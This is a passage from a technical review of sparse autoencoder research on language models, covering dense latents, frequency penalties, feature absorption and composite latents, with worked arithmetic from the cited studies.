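Whether the SAEs without dense latents were also easier to interpret depends on how one averages the latents' scores. The usual automated interpretability score for an SAE is the mean over its latents, each counted once. Smith and colleagues argue that this can be misleading, using the extreme case of a hypothetical SAE whose input has N dimensions. N of its latents reconstruct almost everything but are uninterpretable, while a much larger number each detect one specific pair of adjacent words. Nearly every latent has a perfect description, so the average is excellent,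 but the latents with those descriptions explain hardly any of the activation.

The alternative is to weight each latent's score by how often the latent fires. The weighted average describes a typical firing, which is closer to what someone sees when they inspect the active latents on a piece of text. In the example with 10,000 latents, suppose that the 20 dense ones score 0.1 and all the others score 0.8. The plain average is 0.799, practically the same as if there were no dense latents. The weighted average is

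(10 × 0.1 + 40 × 0.8) / 50 = 0.66,

because the dense latents account for 10 of the 50 firings on an average token.

The same arithmetic limits what the interpretability studies in the JumpReLU paper can show about dense latents. If at most 0.06% of latents are dense, the 405 latents that its human raters judged would include, on average, at most about 0.25 dense latents. The finding that JumpReLU, TopK and Gated latents are about equally interpretable therefore applies to the other 99.9% of the dictionary.

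In their own comparison, Smith and colleagues used automated scores that also covered texts on which a latent did not fire. The unweighted averages showed no clear pattern, though Gated and TopK SAEs scored slightly higher than the JumpReLU variants. The weighted averages differed more clearly between designs. They fell as L0 rose for nearly all SAEs, and the quadratic-frequency version tended to score higher than ordinary JumpReLU. At low L0, however, Gated SAEs had the best weighted scores. Above a certain L0, the quadratic-frequency SAEs became more interpretable as more latents fired, which Smith and colleagues could not explain.

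They also sorted the latents by frequency. At every level of sparsity, latents that fired more often tended to score lower, although the quadratic-frequency SAEs still had some that were both fairly frequent and interpretable. This confirms that the descriptions of frequent latents predict their firing poorly, but it doesn't show whether these latents represent nothing in particular or something that a short description based on sample texts cannot capture.

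### Evidence that the language model itself has dense features

Two 2025 workshop papers, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* and *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo, Wu and Sachan), argued that dense latents reflect something in the language model. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this.

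In their main experiment, Sun and colleagues tested whether training would produce dense latents regardless of what the activations looked like. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents on layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, and found the subspace spanned by the decoder directions of the dense latents. They then removed that subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. For comparison, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace of an equally large set of latents that were not dense. Removing the dense subspace left virtually no dense latents in the new SAE, whereas removing the other subspace had no comparable effect. Longer training did not make dense latents go away, since their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

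The experiment shows that dense latents depend on particular directions in the activations. If they were only an accident of optimisation, the new SAEs should have developed some elsewhere. This is compatible with Smith and colleagues' explanation. A penalty that doesn't single out dense latents allows them to form. Directions along which nearly every token varies make them useful, so removing those directions removes the benefit.

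The geometry points the same way. Most dense latents come in opposed pairs, in which both the encoder templates and the decoder directions of the two latents point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measured this with an antipodality score. For latent i it is the largest value, over all other latents j, of

cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ),

where w is a latent's encoder template, d is its decoder direction, and cos is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. Two opposed latents score close to 1. Two near-duplicates would as well, but Sun and colleagues checked for duplicates and found none. Most dense latents that fired on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The relationship between frequency and pairing also held in GPT-2 small and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

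One would expect opposed pairs of latents if the language model stores a quantity that can be positive or negative on any token. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so the SAE needs one latent for positive values and another for negative values. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the two latents in a pair never fire on the same token. An opposed pair is better understood as one signed number than as two concepts.

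The same workshop paper found that SAEs trained from different random starting points learned the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it. This could happen because rotating the directions of features that are always present need not change L0 or reconstruction error. Suppose two quantities p and q are present on every token, along perpendicular directions u and v. The activation pu + qv can also be written as (p + q)/√2 along the direction halfway between u and v, plus (p − q)/√2 along the direction perpendicular to that. Either way, the SAE needs two active latents and makes no error. When features are rare, L0 favours the original directions, because on a token where only p is present they need one latent and the rotated directions need two. Sun and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that dense latents may span the right subspace without lining up with the model's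 own features.

So the title of their paper overstates the evidence about the latents. The dense subspace is real and reproducible, but an individual dense latent may be an arbitrary mixture of whatever the model represents in that subspace.

### What the dense latents track

Sun and colleagues then tried to find out what these latents represent, using the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, which have about 16,000 latents each. They identified six kinds of latent and created an automatic test for each kind.

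| Kind | What the latents track | Test for membership |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | The topic or entity under discussion at that point in the text | Over 75% of the changes caused by steering go in the expected direction |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Over 20% of the encoder template's length lies in these directions |
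| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens most promoted or suppressed share their first character |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word class predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

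Some of these latents track information that a language model plausibly needs on every token. To predict a full stop, for example, it has to track its position in the sentence. The latents that track sentences and paragraphs are prominent before layer 10. When Sun and colleagues inserted extra line breaks into a text, the paragraph latents did not respond to them, so these latents seem to follow the actual paragraphs.

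The nullspace latents have the best evidence of a function. The unembedding matrix turns the final residual stream into predictions of the next token, and some directions have almost no effect on its output even though activations are large along them. At layer 25, latents aligned with these directions made up 40% of all dense latents. They are hard to interpret from the texts on which they fire. Sun and colleagues removed the information along each such latent's direction and measured the change in the entropy of the model's predictions, which is lower when the model is more confident. Entropy changed far more for some of these latents, and one in particular, than for 50 randomly chosen latents. The effect shrank substantially when they froze the scaling factor in the model's normalisation step, which suggests that the model uses the direction to adjust its confidence through that step.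 Other nullspace latents had a negligible effect on entropy, so their purpose is still unknown.

Alphabet latents are dense only in the last layer, where 114 latents passed the test and 21 of them were dense. Those 21 were about a fifth of the dense latents in that SAE. One fired on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most began with "R". The SAE therefore had roughly 105 dense latents in a dictionary of about 16,000, or 0.6%, which is ten times the highest share in the JumpReLU paper. The two results do not conflict, because this dictionary was an eighth as wide and the last two layers of this model have more dense latents than the middle ones.

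Context-binding latents fire on long stretches of text, and their apparent meaning changes from one text to the next. One pair appeared to separate facts about a casino from its search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues tested these pairs by steering. They let Gemma 2 2B continue a text, then pushed the activations towards one latent in the pair or the other and had it continue again. A language model judged whether each continuation was more like the passages where one latent had fired earlier in the text or those where the other had. For one pair from layer 13, when the judgement changed, it changed in the direction of the push 81.5% of the time. For the eleven best pairs, the judge found 2–5% of cases unclear when it compared continuations with examples from the same text, and 53–80% when the examples came from other texts.

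Sun and colleagues suggest that the model may use these directions as registers that hold whichever topic is current. They cannot rule out that the latents have a fixed but very abstract meaning. If they are registers, such a latent would do badly on the interpretability test that Smith and colleagues used, even though the model depends on it, because no single description fits it.

The other two kinds are weaker explanations. Word class predicts when many dense latents in early layers fire with an AUC of about 0.8, which leaves much of their behaviour unexplained. One opposed pair reconstructs most of the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, and Sun and colleagues also found it in SAEs with other widths and L0 values. But its meaning is unclear, so this category describes only the latents' direction.

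Even with these categories, Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents they examined. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy sums of many sparse features, which an ideal SAE would have separated. They cannot yet tell such a latent from a truly dense feature.

### Does the penalty remove dense latents or split them?

If the activations really do vary along some directions on most tokens, a frequency penalty can only change how the SAE describes that variation. Smith and colleagues say their penalty may break each dense latent into several less frequent ones that are just as obscure, and they suspect that something similar may happen in Gated SAEs.

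Splitting one dense latent into several that fire less often would lower the quadratic-frequency penalty. A latent that fires on 50% of tokens adds 0.5λ to an ordinary L0 penalty, and so do ten latents that each fire on a different 5%. Under the quadratic-frequency penalty with f₀ at 10%, the single latent adds 3λ and the ten together add 0.75λ. All ten could share the original decoder direction, so the output need not change, provided the encoder can divide the tokens among them. The split would also be hard to notice in the frequency distribution, where it might add only a few hundred latents at 5% among 131,000.

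Sun and colleagues found that at least some dense latents reconstruct directions along which activations are large. Dropping those directions should have raised the penalised SAE's reconstruction error a good deal, but the error rose only slightly. Some splitting is therefore likely, and less frequent latents probably reconstruct most of what the dense ones used to, though Smith and colleagues did not check this.

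When interpretability scores are weighted by how often each latent fires, ten latents that fire on 5% of tokens count as much as one that fires on 50%. Splitting a latent into equally obscure parts would therefore leave the weighted average unchanged. The average tended to rise, which suggests that the new latents are easier to describe, but they could still be further from the model's own features. A reader commenting on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the update that introduces the penalty, objected that if dense latents are the axes of a dense subspace, cutting them into rarer pieces would misrepresent the model even while interpretability scores improved. The same reader considered the penalty ad hoc, whereas the usual sparsity penalty is related to the length of the shortest description of the activations.

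Smith and colleagues agreed that something like this was quite plausible. They defended ad hoc training methods in general, saying that these often work well if the evaluation measures what one cares about. The reader answered that automated interpretability scores do not reliably do that. Smith and colleagues had not tried the new SAEs on tasks such as steering or probing, which might have provided a check that does not depend on descriptions.

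Google DeepMind has since adopted a frequency penalty in its public SAEs. It trained the SAEs for the Gemma 3 models with a penalty on deviations from a target L0 and a secondary penalty on high-frequency latents (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, this prevented such latents from forming. Sun and colleagues, one of whom co-invented the frequency penalty, had earlier criticised attempts to eliminate dense latents with penalties. They would prefer SAEs that reserve part of their capacity for dense subspaces, so that the remaining latents have only sparse features to represent.

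## Why do general latents stop firing where more specific ones do?

A frequency penalty may break a dense latent into several rarer ones, and widening the dictionary has a similar effect on ordinary latents. A small SAE may have one latent for mathematics, while a larger SAE has separate latents for algebra and geometry. Bricken and colleagues first described this effect and called it feature splitting.

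Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents that respond to a token's first letter. In one Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they found two latents for the letter L, one firing on lower-case "l" and the other on upper-case "L". Both are easy to recognise, and together they cover the concept.

Another SAE in the collection has a gap that is much harder to notice. Its latent 6510 fires on tokens that start with S, but not on "short", even though the language model can spell that word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead, and its decoder direction contains some of the direction for "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption: a more specific latent fires in place of the general one and supplies the general feature's direction as well as its own.

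Checking latent 6510 against a word list shows where it fails to fire, which can't be seen from the texts that activate it. No such list exists for a concept such as deception, so a monitor that relied on one latent could miss cases without anyone knowing.

### The arithmetic of a parent and a child

Absorption arises when a specific feature implies a more general one. For example, every "short" token starts with S. Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a toy model with four features, whose directions are perpendicular and have length one. The general feature, or parent, is present on 25% of inputs. The specific feature, or child, is present on 5%, and only together with the parent, so the parent appears alone on 20%.

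| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents, correct code | Active latents, absorbed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 20% | 1 (parent) | 1 (parent) |
| Parent and child | 5% | 2 (parent and child) | 1 (child) |
| Average over all inputs | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both codes reconstruct every input perfectly. Let p and c be the directions of the two features. In the absorbed code, the parent latent's encoder template is p − c, so its reading is 1 on the input p but 1 − 1 = 0 on the input p + c. The child latent keeps the template c, but its decoder direction becomes p + c, so it reconstructs both features by itself. The absorbed code is strictly better on the frontier plot because it has the same error with one-sixth fewer active latents.

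An L1 penalty also favours absorption, though by a smaller margin. If decoder directions must have length one, the child latent has to fire at √2, or about 1.41, to produce p + c. The average sum of strengths is then 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27, compared with 0.30 for the correct code. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, the original blog post on this model, reports a trained SAE in which the child latent fired at 1.42 and the parent latent at 0 when both features were present. When the four features were independent, the SAE learned each of them correctly.

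L1 also rewards every step towards absorption. Suppose the child latent supplies a share δ of the parent's strength and the parent latent supplies the rest. The sum of strengths on a joint input is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²),

which falls from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. The number of active latents, by contrast, stays at two until the parent latent switches off completely. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, prove for features of any strength that both L1 and TopK favour absorption when reconstruction is equal. In a TopK SAE the benefit is that absorption frees one of the k places for a latent that can reduce the error elsewhere.

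This benefit depends on active latents being scarce. Chanin and colleagues also trained a BatchTopK SAE with k = 2 on 12 features. Ten were independent and present 15% of the time, the parent was present 40% of the time, and the child accompanied it in 60% of those cases. The correct code needs 10 × 0.15 + 0.40 + 0.24 = 2.14 active latents on average, which exceeds the budget of 2. The SAE learned the absorbed code, which needs only 1.90. The experiment doesn't show whether the SAE would have learned the correct code with a large enough budget, but SAEs trained on language models always leave some error, so an extra active latent is always useful.

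Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proved a more general result for L1 dictionary learning. In an optimal dictionary, no latent can fire only on inputs where another latent also fires, unless the two have identical directions. A latent for "labrador" and a latent for "dog" therefore cannot coexist if the second fires on every dog. The dictionary can instead have a separate latent for each breed, which is splitting, or a few breed latents and one for all remaining dogs, which is absorption. A missing "dog" latent in a wide SAE is therefore not evidence that the language model lacks the concept.

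Dorrell checked the condition on an L1 SAE trained on GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. The SAE did violate it on French text, German text and code, which differ from its training data, so a real dictionary can fail the test. The condition is necessary for an optimum but not sufficient, and Dorrell derived it without modelling the encoder of any particular design. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that absorption patterns can be partial minima of the training loss, which helps explain why they persist even with careful training.

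### Imperfect hierarchies and attempted repairs

Features in language models are less uniform than those in the table. When Chanin and colleagues varied the parent feature's strength slightly, the child latent could no longer supply the right amount of the parent feature on every input. The parent latent fired weakly as a correction, at 0.22, when both features had strength 1, but did not fire when the parent feature's strength dropped to 0.75. They call this partial absorption.

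Absorption can also occur when the child sometimes appears without its parent, but then reconstruction is less accurate. In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, the child appeared alone in 5% of its cases. With a small L1 penalty, the parent latent still fired on joint inputs, at 0.61 instead of 1. With a penalty four times as large, the parent latent stopped firing on them, and the child latent fired at 0.70 when the child appeared alone. The child latent's strength of 1.40 on joint inputs suggests that its direction lay halfway between the two features. If so, when the child appeared alone, the latent reconstructed it at half strength and added the absent parent at half strength, giving a squared error of 0.5 on an input whose squared length is 1.

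Absorption requires the encoder and decoder to differ, since the parent latent's encoder points along p − c and its decoder along p. Forcing them to share weights removed absorption in the toy model, but with ten features packed into nine dimensions, the SAE could no longer reconstruct perfectly. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up post, reports that SAEs with shared weights trained on Gemma 2 2B still appeared to have absorption or something like it, and that sharing weights also failed in toy models with fewer latents than features.

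Jin and colleagues propose a penalty that compares a latent's firings across a whole batch. For two latents with similar decoder directions, it sums each latent's squared strengths over the batch, takes the square root of each sum, and adds the results. Consider a batch of five inputs, four with the parent alone and one with both features. The penalty is √5 + √1 = 3.24 for the correct code and √4 + √2 = 3.41 for the absorbed code, so the correct code now has the lower penalty. The full method weights the penalty by how similar the two directions are, so that it doesn't affect unrelated latents.

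They report that this reduced splitting and absorption without worsening reconstruction. Their proof that the penalty discourages absorption relies on the parent being much stronger or more frequent than whatever the child adds. This condition held for 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs in their trained SAEs. Some increase in active latents seems unavoidable, because the correct code has to activate the parent latent in more places, but the increase is small if the child accounts for only a small share of its parent's cases.

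### How researchers measure absorption in a language model

To detect absorption, one needs to know where the general feature is present. Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letter of a token and recorded the activation at that token. Their procedure for each letter is as follows:

1. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the letter from the activation. The probe also supplies a direction for "starts with this letter".
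2. They find the SAE's main latents for the letter. They begin with the most predictive one and add another only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of cases caught, and 1 is perfect.) This way, a harmless split such as "l" and "L" does not count as a failure.
3. They collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires.
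4. On each missed token, they estimate how much switching off each other latent would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter.
5. They count the token as a case of absorption if one latent has a far larger effect than any other and its direction overlaps with the probe's.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe classified correctly.

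The fourth step shows that the model uses the absorbed information. On "short", latent 1085 had a much larger effect on the answer than any other latent. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed that component from latent 1085, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect on the answer.

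The measure is deliberately conservative. It counts only cases where the main latents don't fire at all, so it misses partial absorption, and it also misses absorption shared among several latents. It stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, attention has copied the letter to the position where the model gives its answer, so changing the activation at the original token has little effect.

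Karvonen and colleagues extended the measure for SAEBench by replacing the intervention with a calculation that works at every layer. Let M be the amount of the letter's direction that the main latents contribute to the reconstruction, and A the amount that other latents contribute. On tokens where the probe is right and M falls short of the amount in the original activation, the score is

A / (A + M).

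The absorption score for a token is zero on the other tokens, and an SAE's score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly. In the toy example of partial absorption, the parent latent supplied 0.22 of the parent's strength and the child latent 0.78. The SAEBench formula gives 0.78 for that input, whereas the original measure would not count it.

The extended measure catches more absorption, but it may also count things that are not absorption. In Karvonen and colleagues' settings, every latent with a positive contribution counts towards A, however slightly its direction overlaps with the probe's. Latents with negative contributions don't count, so chance overlaps add up instead of cancelling. An SAE with many weak, spurious firings could therefore get a worse score even if its main latents fired on every case.

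### Sparsity, width and design

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets that they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Their own sets included both L1 and TopK SAEs. The absorption rate differed widely between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers. It was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0.

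SAEBench shows the same two trends. Absorption falls as L0 rises, as the toy model would suggest, because an SAE that can use more latents per input gains less by keeping one inactive. It falls even though more active latents mean more chance overlaps, which should raise the absorption score.

However, raising L0 doesn't solve the problem well. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents in low-L0 SAEs missed many cases but were usually right when they fired, while those in high-L0 SAEs caught more cases but also fired on many wrong tokens. F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half, but even at those values no SAE matched the linear probe. The best L0 also differed between letters, and rare ones such as Z did best at the lowest values.

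Widening an SAE's dictionary worsens absorption, because it makes room for more specific latents, each of which can take over some of a general latent's cases. Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and absorption worsened with width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents followed the same trend. But loss recovered and automated interpretability scores improved with width, so widening an ordinary SAE makes its reconstructions more accurate while leaving more gaps in its general latents. Width also affects interventions. When Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter that Gemma 2 2B named by switching one first-letter latent off and another on, SAEs with 16,000 latents worked better than those with 65,000.

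At the same width, however, every newer design in SAEBench, including Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK, had less absorption and better reconstruction than the ReLU SAE. The newer designs can rank differently on the two measures. P-annealing keeps the ReLU architecture but gradually changes the L1 penalty during training so that it comes closer to counting active latents. P-annealed SAEs consistently had less absorption than Gated SAEs but recovered less of the language model's loss.

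The toy model does not explain why ReLU SAEs do worst. In it, absorption cuts the number of active latents by a sixth but the L1 penalty by only a tenth, so the model would predict more absorption in designs that control L0 directly. One possible explanation is that even slight absorption lowers the L1 penalty, so training can reach complete absorption gradually, whereas only complete absorption lowers the number of active latents. The scoring formula may also exaggerate the difference, because shrinkage lowers the main latents' contribution M and the many weak firings of ReLU SAEs add to A. Karvonen and colleagues did not test either explanation. Their absorption results also come only from first letters, which are unusual parent features because each has thousands of children.

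### When is one shared latent cheaper than several specific ones?

In first-letter absorption, the specific latents remain and the general one fails to fire on some of the inputs it should cover. A general latent can also replace the specific ones. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls this second case absorption too, though it is a different phenomenon, and derives a formula for when it is advantageous.

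Suppose a family of features, such as apple, banana and pear, shares a direction v of length one. Each member also has a component of its own with length α, perpendicular to v and to the other members' components. If k members are present at once, an SAE can activate k specific latents. It then makes no error and pays a penalty of λk, where λ is the penalty per active latent. Alternatively, it can activate one latent along v with strength k. This costs only λ in penalties but loses all the individual components, for a squared error of α²k. The shared latent is cheaper when λ exceeds

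λ_c = α²k / (k − 1).

For α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.5 with two members present and about 0.31 with five. With only one member present there is no boundary, because the shared latent saves nothing and still makes an error. This is the case in the first-letter task, where each token is only one word. The formula is therefore consistent with the survival of the "short" latent but does not predict where the "starts with S" latent will have gaps.

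In artificial data with 30 combinations of family size and α, the predicted boundary was always within 5.3% of the observed one. But this check only compared the calculated costs of the two codes on random samples, so it mainly confirms the algebra. In a harder test, trained TopK SAEs switched codes where the formula predicted, to within one step of the sparsity budget, in 12 of 16 combinations. The four failures were all in the largest families, where the SAEs learned the shared direction as well as some individual components.

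The evidence from a language model is weaker. Zhang and colleagues tested TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M using families of nouns from the lexical database WordNet. They preregistered a prediction that the estimated boundary would correlate at −0.6 or lower with the share of family members that activated the same top latent. The correlation was +0.41, which they attributed to differences in family size. They then developed another statistic, which compares how well the SAE's decoder directions match the parent and the children. With family size controlled for, this statistic correlated with the estimated boundary at −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11 on held-out families. Random groupings of words did not reproduce these correlations.

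The second result is a real test on new families, but the statistic takes a different form in each of the two layers, and the signal was weaker in layer 9 and absent in layer 3. The formula also uses the number of family members present, while the estimate uses the size of the whole family. So the boundary correctly describes the trade-off between the two codes under its assumptions, but it is not yet a reliable guide to what SAEs learn from language models.

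### Do trained autoencoders reach the predicted optimum?

Most of these arguments concern the code with the lowest loss, which training may never find. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) set out to map when ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty recover nested features and when they merge them. The artificial data had 256 features in 64 dimensions. In a chosen share of pairs, one feature appeared only if the other did. Recovery meant that every feature had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, and merging meant that some latent closely matched a combination of two features.

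Neither outcome occurred in any of 200 training runs, or in 3,300 further runs with a faster training method that covered every planned setting. (Recovery was impossible in 1,100 of the further runs, which had only 128 latents.) Instead, the SAEs settled into what Plascencia calls a diffuse phase. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the typical feature's best-matching latent had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7. The share of latents active on an input was 10 to 28 times the true share of active features. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing.

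The share of nested pairs had little effect, which seems to contradict the toy model of Chanin and colleagues. However, the nested features were also much rarer than the others, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of nesting from that of rarity. A larger problem is that the codes were hardly sparse. The reported densities imply that an average input activated between 75 and 123 latents in all ten settings of the main experiment, more than the 64 dimensions of the data. Reconstruction is trivial with that many active latents, and the SAE gains little from dropping one. Plascencia counted even minute activations as firings, so the number of latents that contributed substantially to the reconstruction may have been lower.

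SAEs for language models usually have an L0 far below the number of dimensions, a range where absorption is well documented. The diffuse phase is therefore weak evidence against the theory of absorption, but it adds to the evidence from Korznikov and colleagues that an SAE can reconstruct well without finding the true features.

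## Why does one latent come to stand for a combination of features?

In absorption, one feature implies another, but sparsity can also merge unrelated features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose the six features have mutually perpendicular directions of length one, and every input contains one colour and one shape, both at strength 1. An SAE could learn one latent for each feature or one for each of the nine combinations, such as "red triangle".

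| | One latent per feature | One latent per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary width | 6 | 9 |
| Active latents per input | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of strengths | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

A combination latent fires at √2, or 1.41, because its direction also has length one. L0 and L1 penalties both favour the nine combinations. Combination latents can be easy to describe, so they would not score badly on an automated interpretability test. But the dictionary no longer has a latent for red, so anyone who wanted to switch off red would have to find three latents.

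### When separate latents win

The SAE needs enough width for composite latents, but it does not need all nine at once. If it adds a latent for red triangles to the six separate ones, L0 falls from 2 to 1.89, because one input in nine now needs one latent instead of two. The reduction is proportional to how often the combination occurs, so latents for the most common combinations lower L0 the most. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, there are 200 features but 10,000 combinations. Each composite latent would then help on very few inputs, and the SAE could probably use the width better.

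Composite latents also do worse than separate ones when the strengths of the two features vary independently. A "red triangle" latent adds red and triangle in a fixed ratio. If that ratio is 1:1 and the features have strengths a and b, its best reconstruction contains (a + b)/2 of each, which leaves a squared error of (a − b)²/2. For strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average error is 1/12. Two separate latents would leave no error if both could be active. But if the SAE allows only one active latent per input, separate latents must drop the weaker feature, and the average error rises to 1/6. A strict enough limit on active latents therefore favours composite latents even when feature strengths vary independently.

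### A toy model with two groups of features

Demian Till argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (2024) that the L1 penalty would lead SAEs to learn common combinations of features. Anders, Neo and colleagues tested this on a very small network in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024). Their data had two groups of two features, and each input contained one feature from each group. The network compressed the four features into two dimensions, storing each group as a pair of opposite directions, with the two pairs at right angles. Anders and colleagues then trained L1 SAEs on these two-dimensional activations, using five learning rates and five penalty strengths.

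When the two features in an input always had equal strength, the SAEs mostly learned pairs of features, represented by the diagonals between the true directions. Only one of five SAEs trained with the same settings found any true feature. The researchers were surprised that the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly when the strengths varied independently.

A commenter on the post pointed out that equal strengths put every activation on a diagonal, so the diagonals are the natural axes of that dataset. Anders agreed that the first result does not show composition. A similar calculation explains the second result. Latents along the true directions fire at a and b, and their sum averages 1. Two neighbouring diagonals can also reconstruct any such input exactly, and their strengths sum to √2 times the larger of a and b, which averages 0.94. The L1 penalty is therefore slightly lower for the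 diagonals. An L0 penalty would be the same for both codes, since each uses two latents. The diagonals can reconstruct these inputs only because four diagonals cover a plane as well as the four true directions do. In the example with three colours and three shapes, composite latents cannot reconstruct unequal strengths exactly.

When Anders and colleagues let 75% of inputs contain a single feature, the SAEs found the true features more often, but not reliably. By the same calculation, the true directions now have the lower average sum (0.63 against 0.77), so SAEs that still learned pairs had not reached the optimum of their training objective. Till noted in the comments that many of the SAEs seemed to have this problem. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to learn the true features as the groups grow and each pair becomes rare. Their experiment shows that composition can happen, but is poor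 evidence of how common it is in language models.

They also tried Till's proposed remedy, a penalty on the cosine similarity between decoder directions. Penalising the average similarity changed nothing, because the four diagonals are as far apart as the four true directions. Penalising the average absolute similarity sometimes made two latents collapse onto the same direction. A duplicate had similarities of 1, 0 and 0 with the other three latents. It had to pass through a position where all three were 0.71 in size to reach an unused direction, and the higher penalty there kept it in place.

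### What a wider dictionary adds

Leask and colleagues looked for composition in a real language model by comparing SAEs of different widths trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. In a method they call stitching, they add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measure the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent supplies information the smaller SAE lacked, and if it rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and now adds it twice. To sort latents quickly, they count one as novel if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE.

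Of the larger SAE's latents, 657 were novel when the width doubled from 768 to 1,536. One of them fires on "make sure". Its closest counterpart in the smaller SAE, with a similarity of 0.35, fires on words such as "suggest" and "note". *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post on this work by Bussmann and Leask, reports that 628 of the 657 novel latents reduced the error when added alone, compared with 281 of the other 879.

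Bussmann and Leask put the novel share at about 35% overall. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, later summarised the result as only one-third of latents being novel when the width doubles. This is a share of all latents in the larger dictionary, not just the added ones. If an SAE grows from 1,000 to 2,000 latents and 35% of the 2,000 are novel, then 700 are novel and 1,300 resemble the original 1,000. On this count, roughly 700 of the 1,000 extra latents add new information and 300 describe old information more sparsely.

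When Leask and colleagues swapped groups of similar latents from the larger SAE into the smaller one, L0 almost always fell, although the error usually rose. Some of the swapped latents each resembled several latents in the smaller SAE. Composition would produce this, since a "blue square" latent resembles both a "blue" latent and a "square" latent, but splitting would not.

The 0.7 threshold only roughly separates composite latents from new ones. A latent that combines two perpendicular features equally has a similarity of 0.707 with each, just above the threshold. One that combines three has a similarity of 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even if the smaller SAE already had all three.

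A wider SAE keeps some latents from smaller SAEs instead of replacing them all with finer or more complex ones. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared SAEs trained on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,000 latents. The matching threshold was again 0.7, so some matches could be composite latents that contain the original feature. But when the comparison used activations instead of directions, 60% of latents persisted for one model and 66% for the other.

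### Decomposing the decoder directions

If a latent is composite, it should be possible to break its direction into simpler ones. Leask and colleagues did this with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on activations. They trained theirs on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to rebuild each direction, explaining 55% of the variance.

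Many of the decompositions make sense. The Albert Einstein latent breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The rugby latent includes meta-latents for sports, Ireland and words starting with R, and the Android latent includes ones for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse.

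To test the decompositions more systematically, they gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The test is fairly easy because the four wrong options were random latents, so knowing the general topic would often be enough.

These examples also differ from the red triangle in that Einstein is always a German-born scientist, whereas a red object need not be a triangle. A latent for Einstein that includes the direction for "scientist" therefore looks more like absorption than a merger of independent features. A meta-SAE cannot distinguish the two because it uses only the directions, which don't show which features occur together.

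### Similarity between decoder directions
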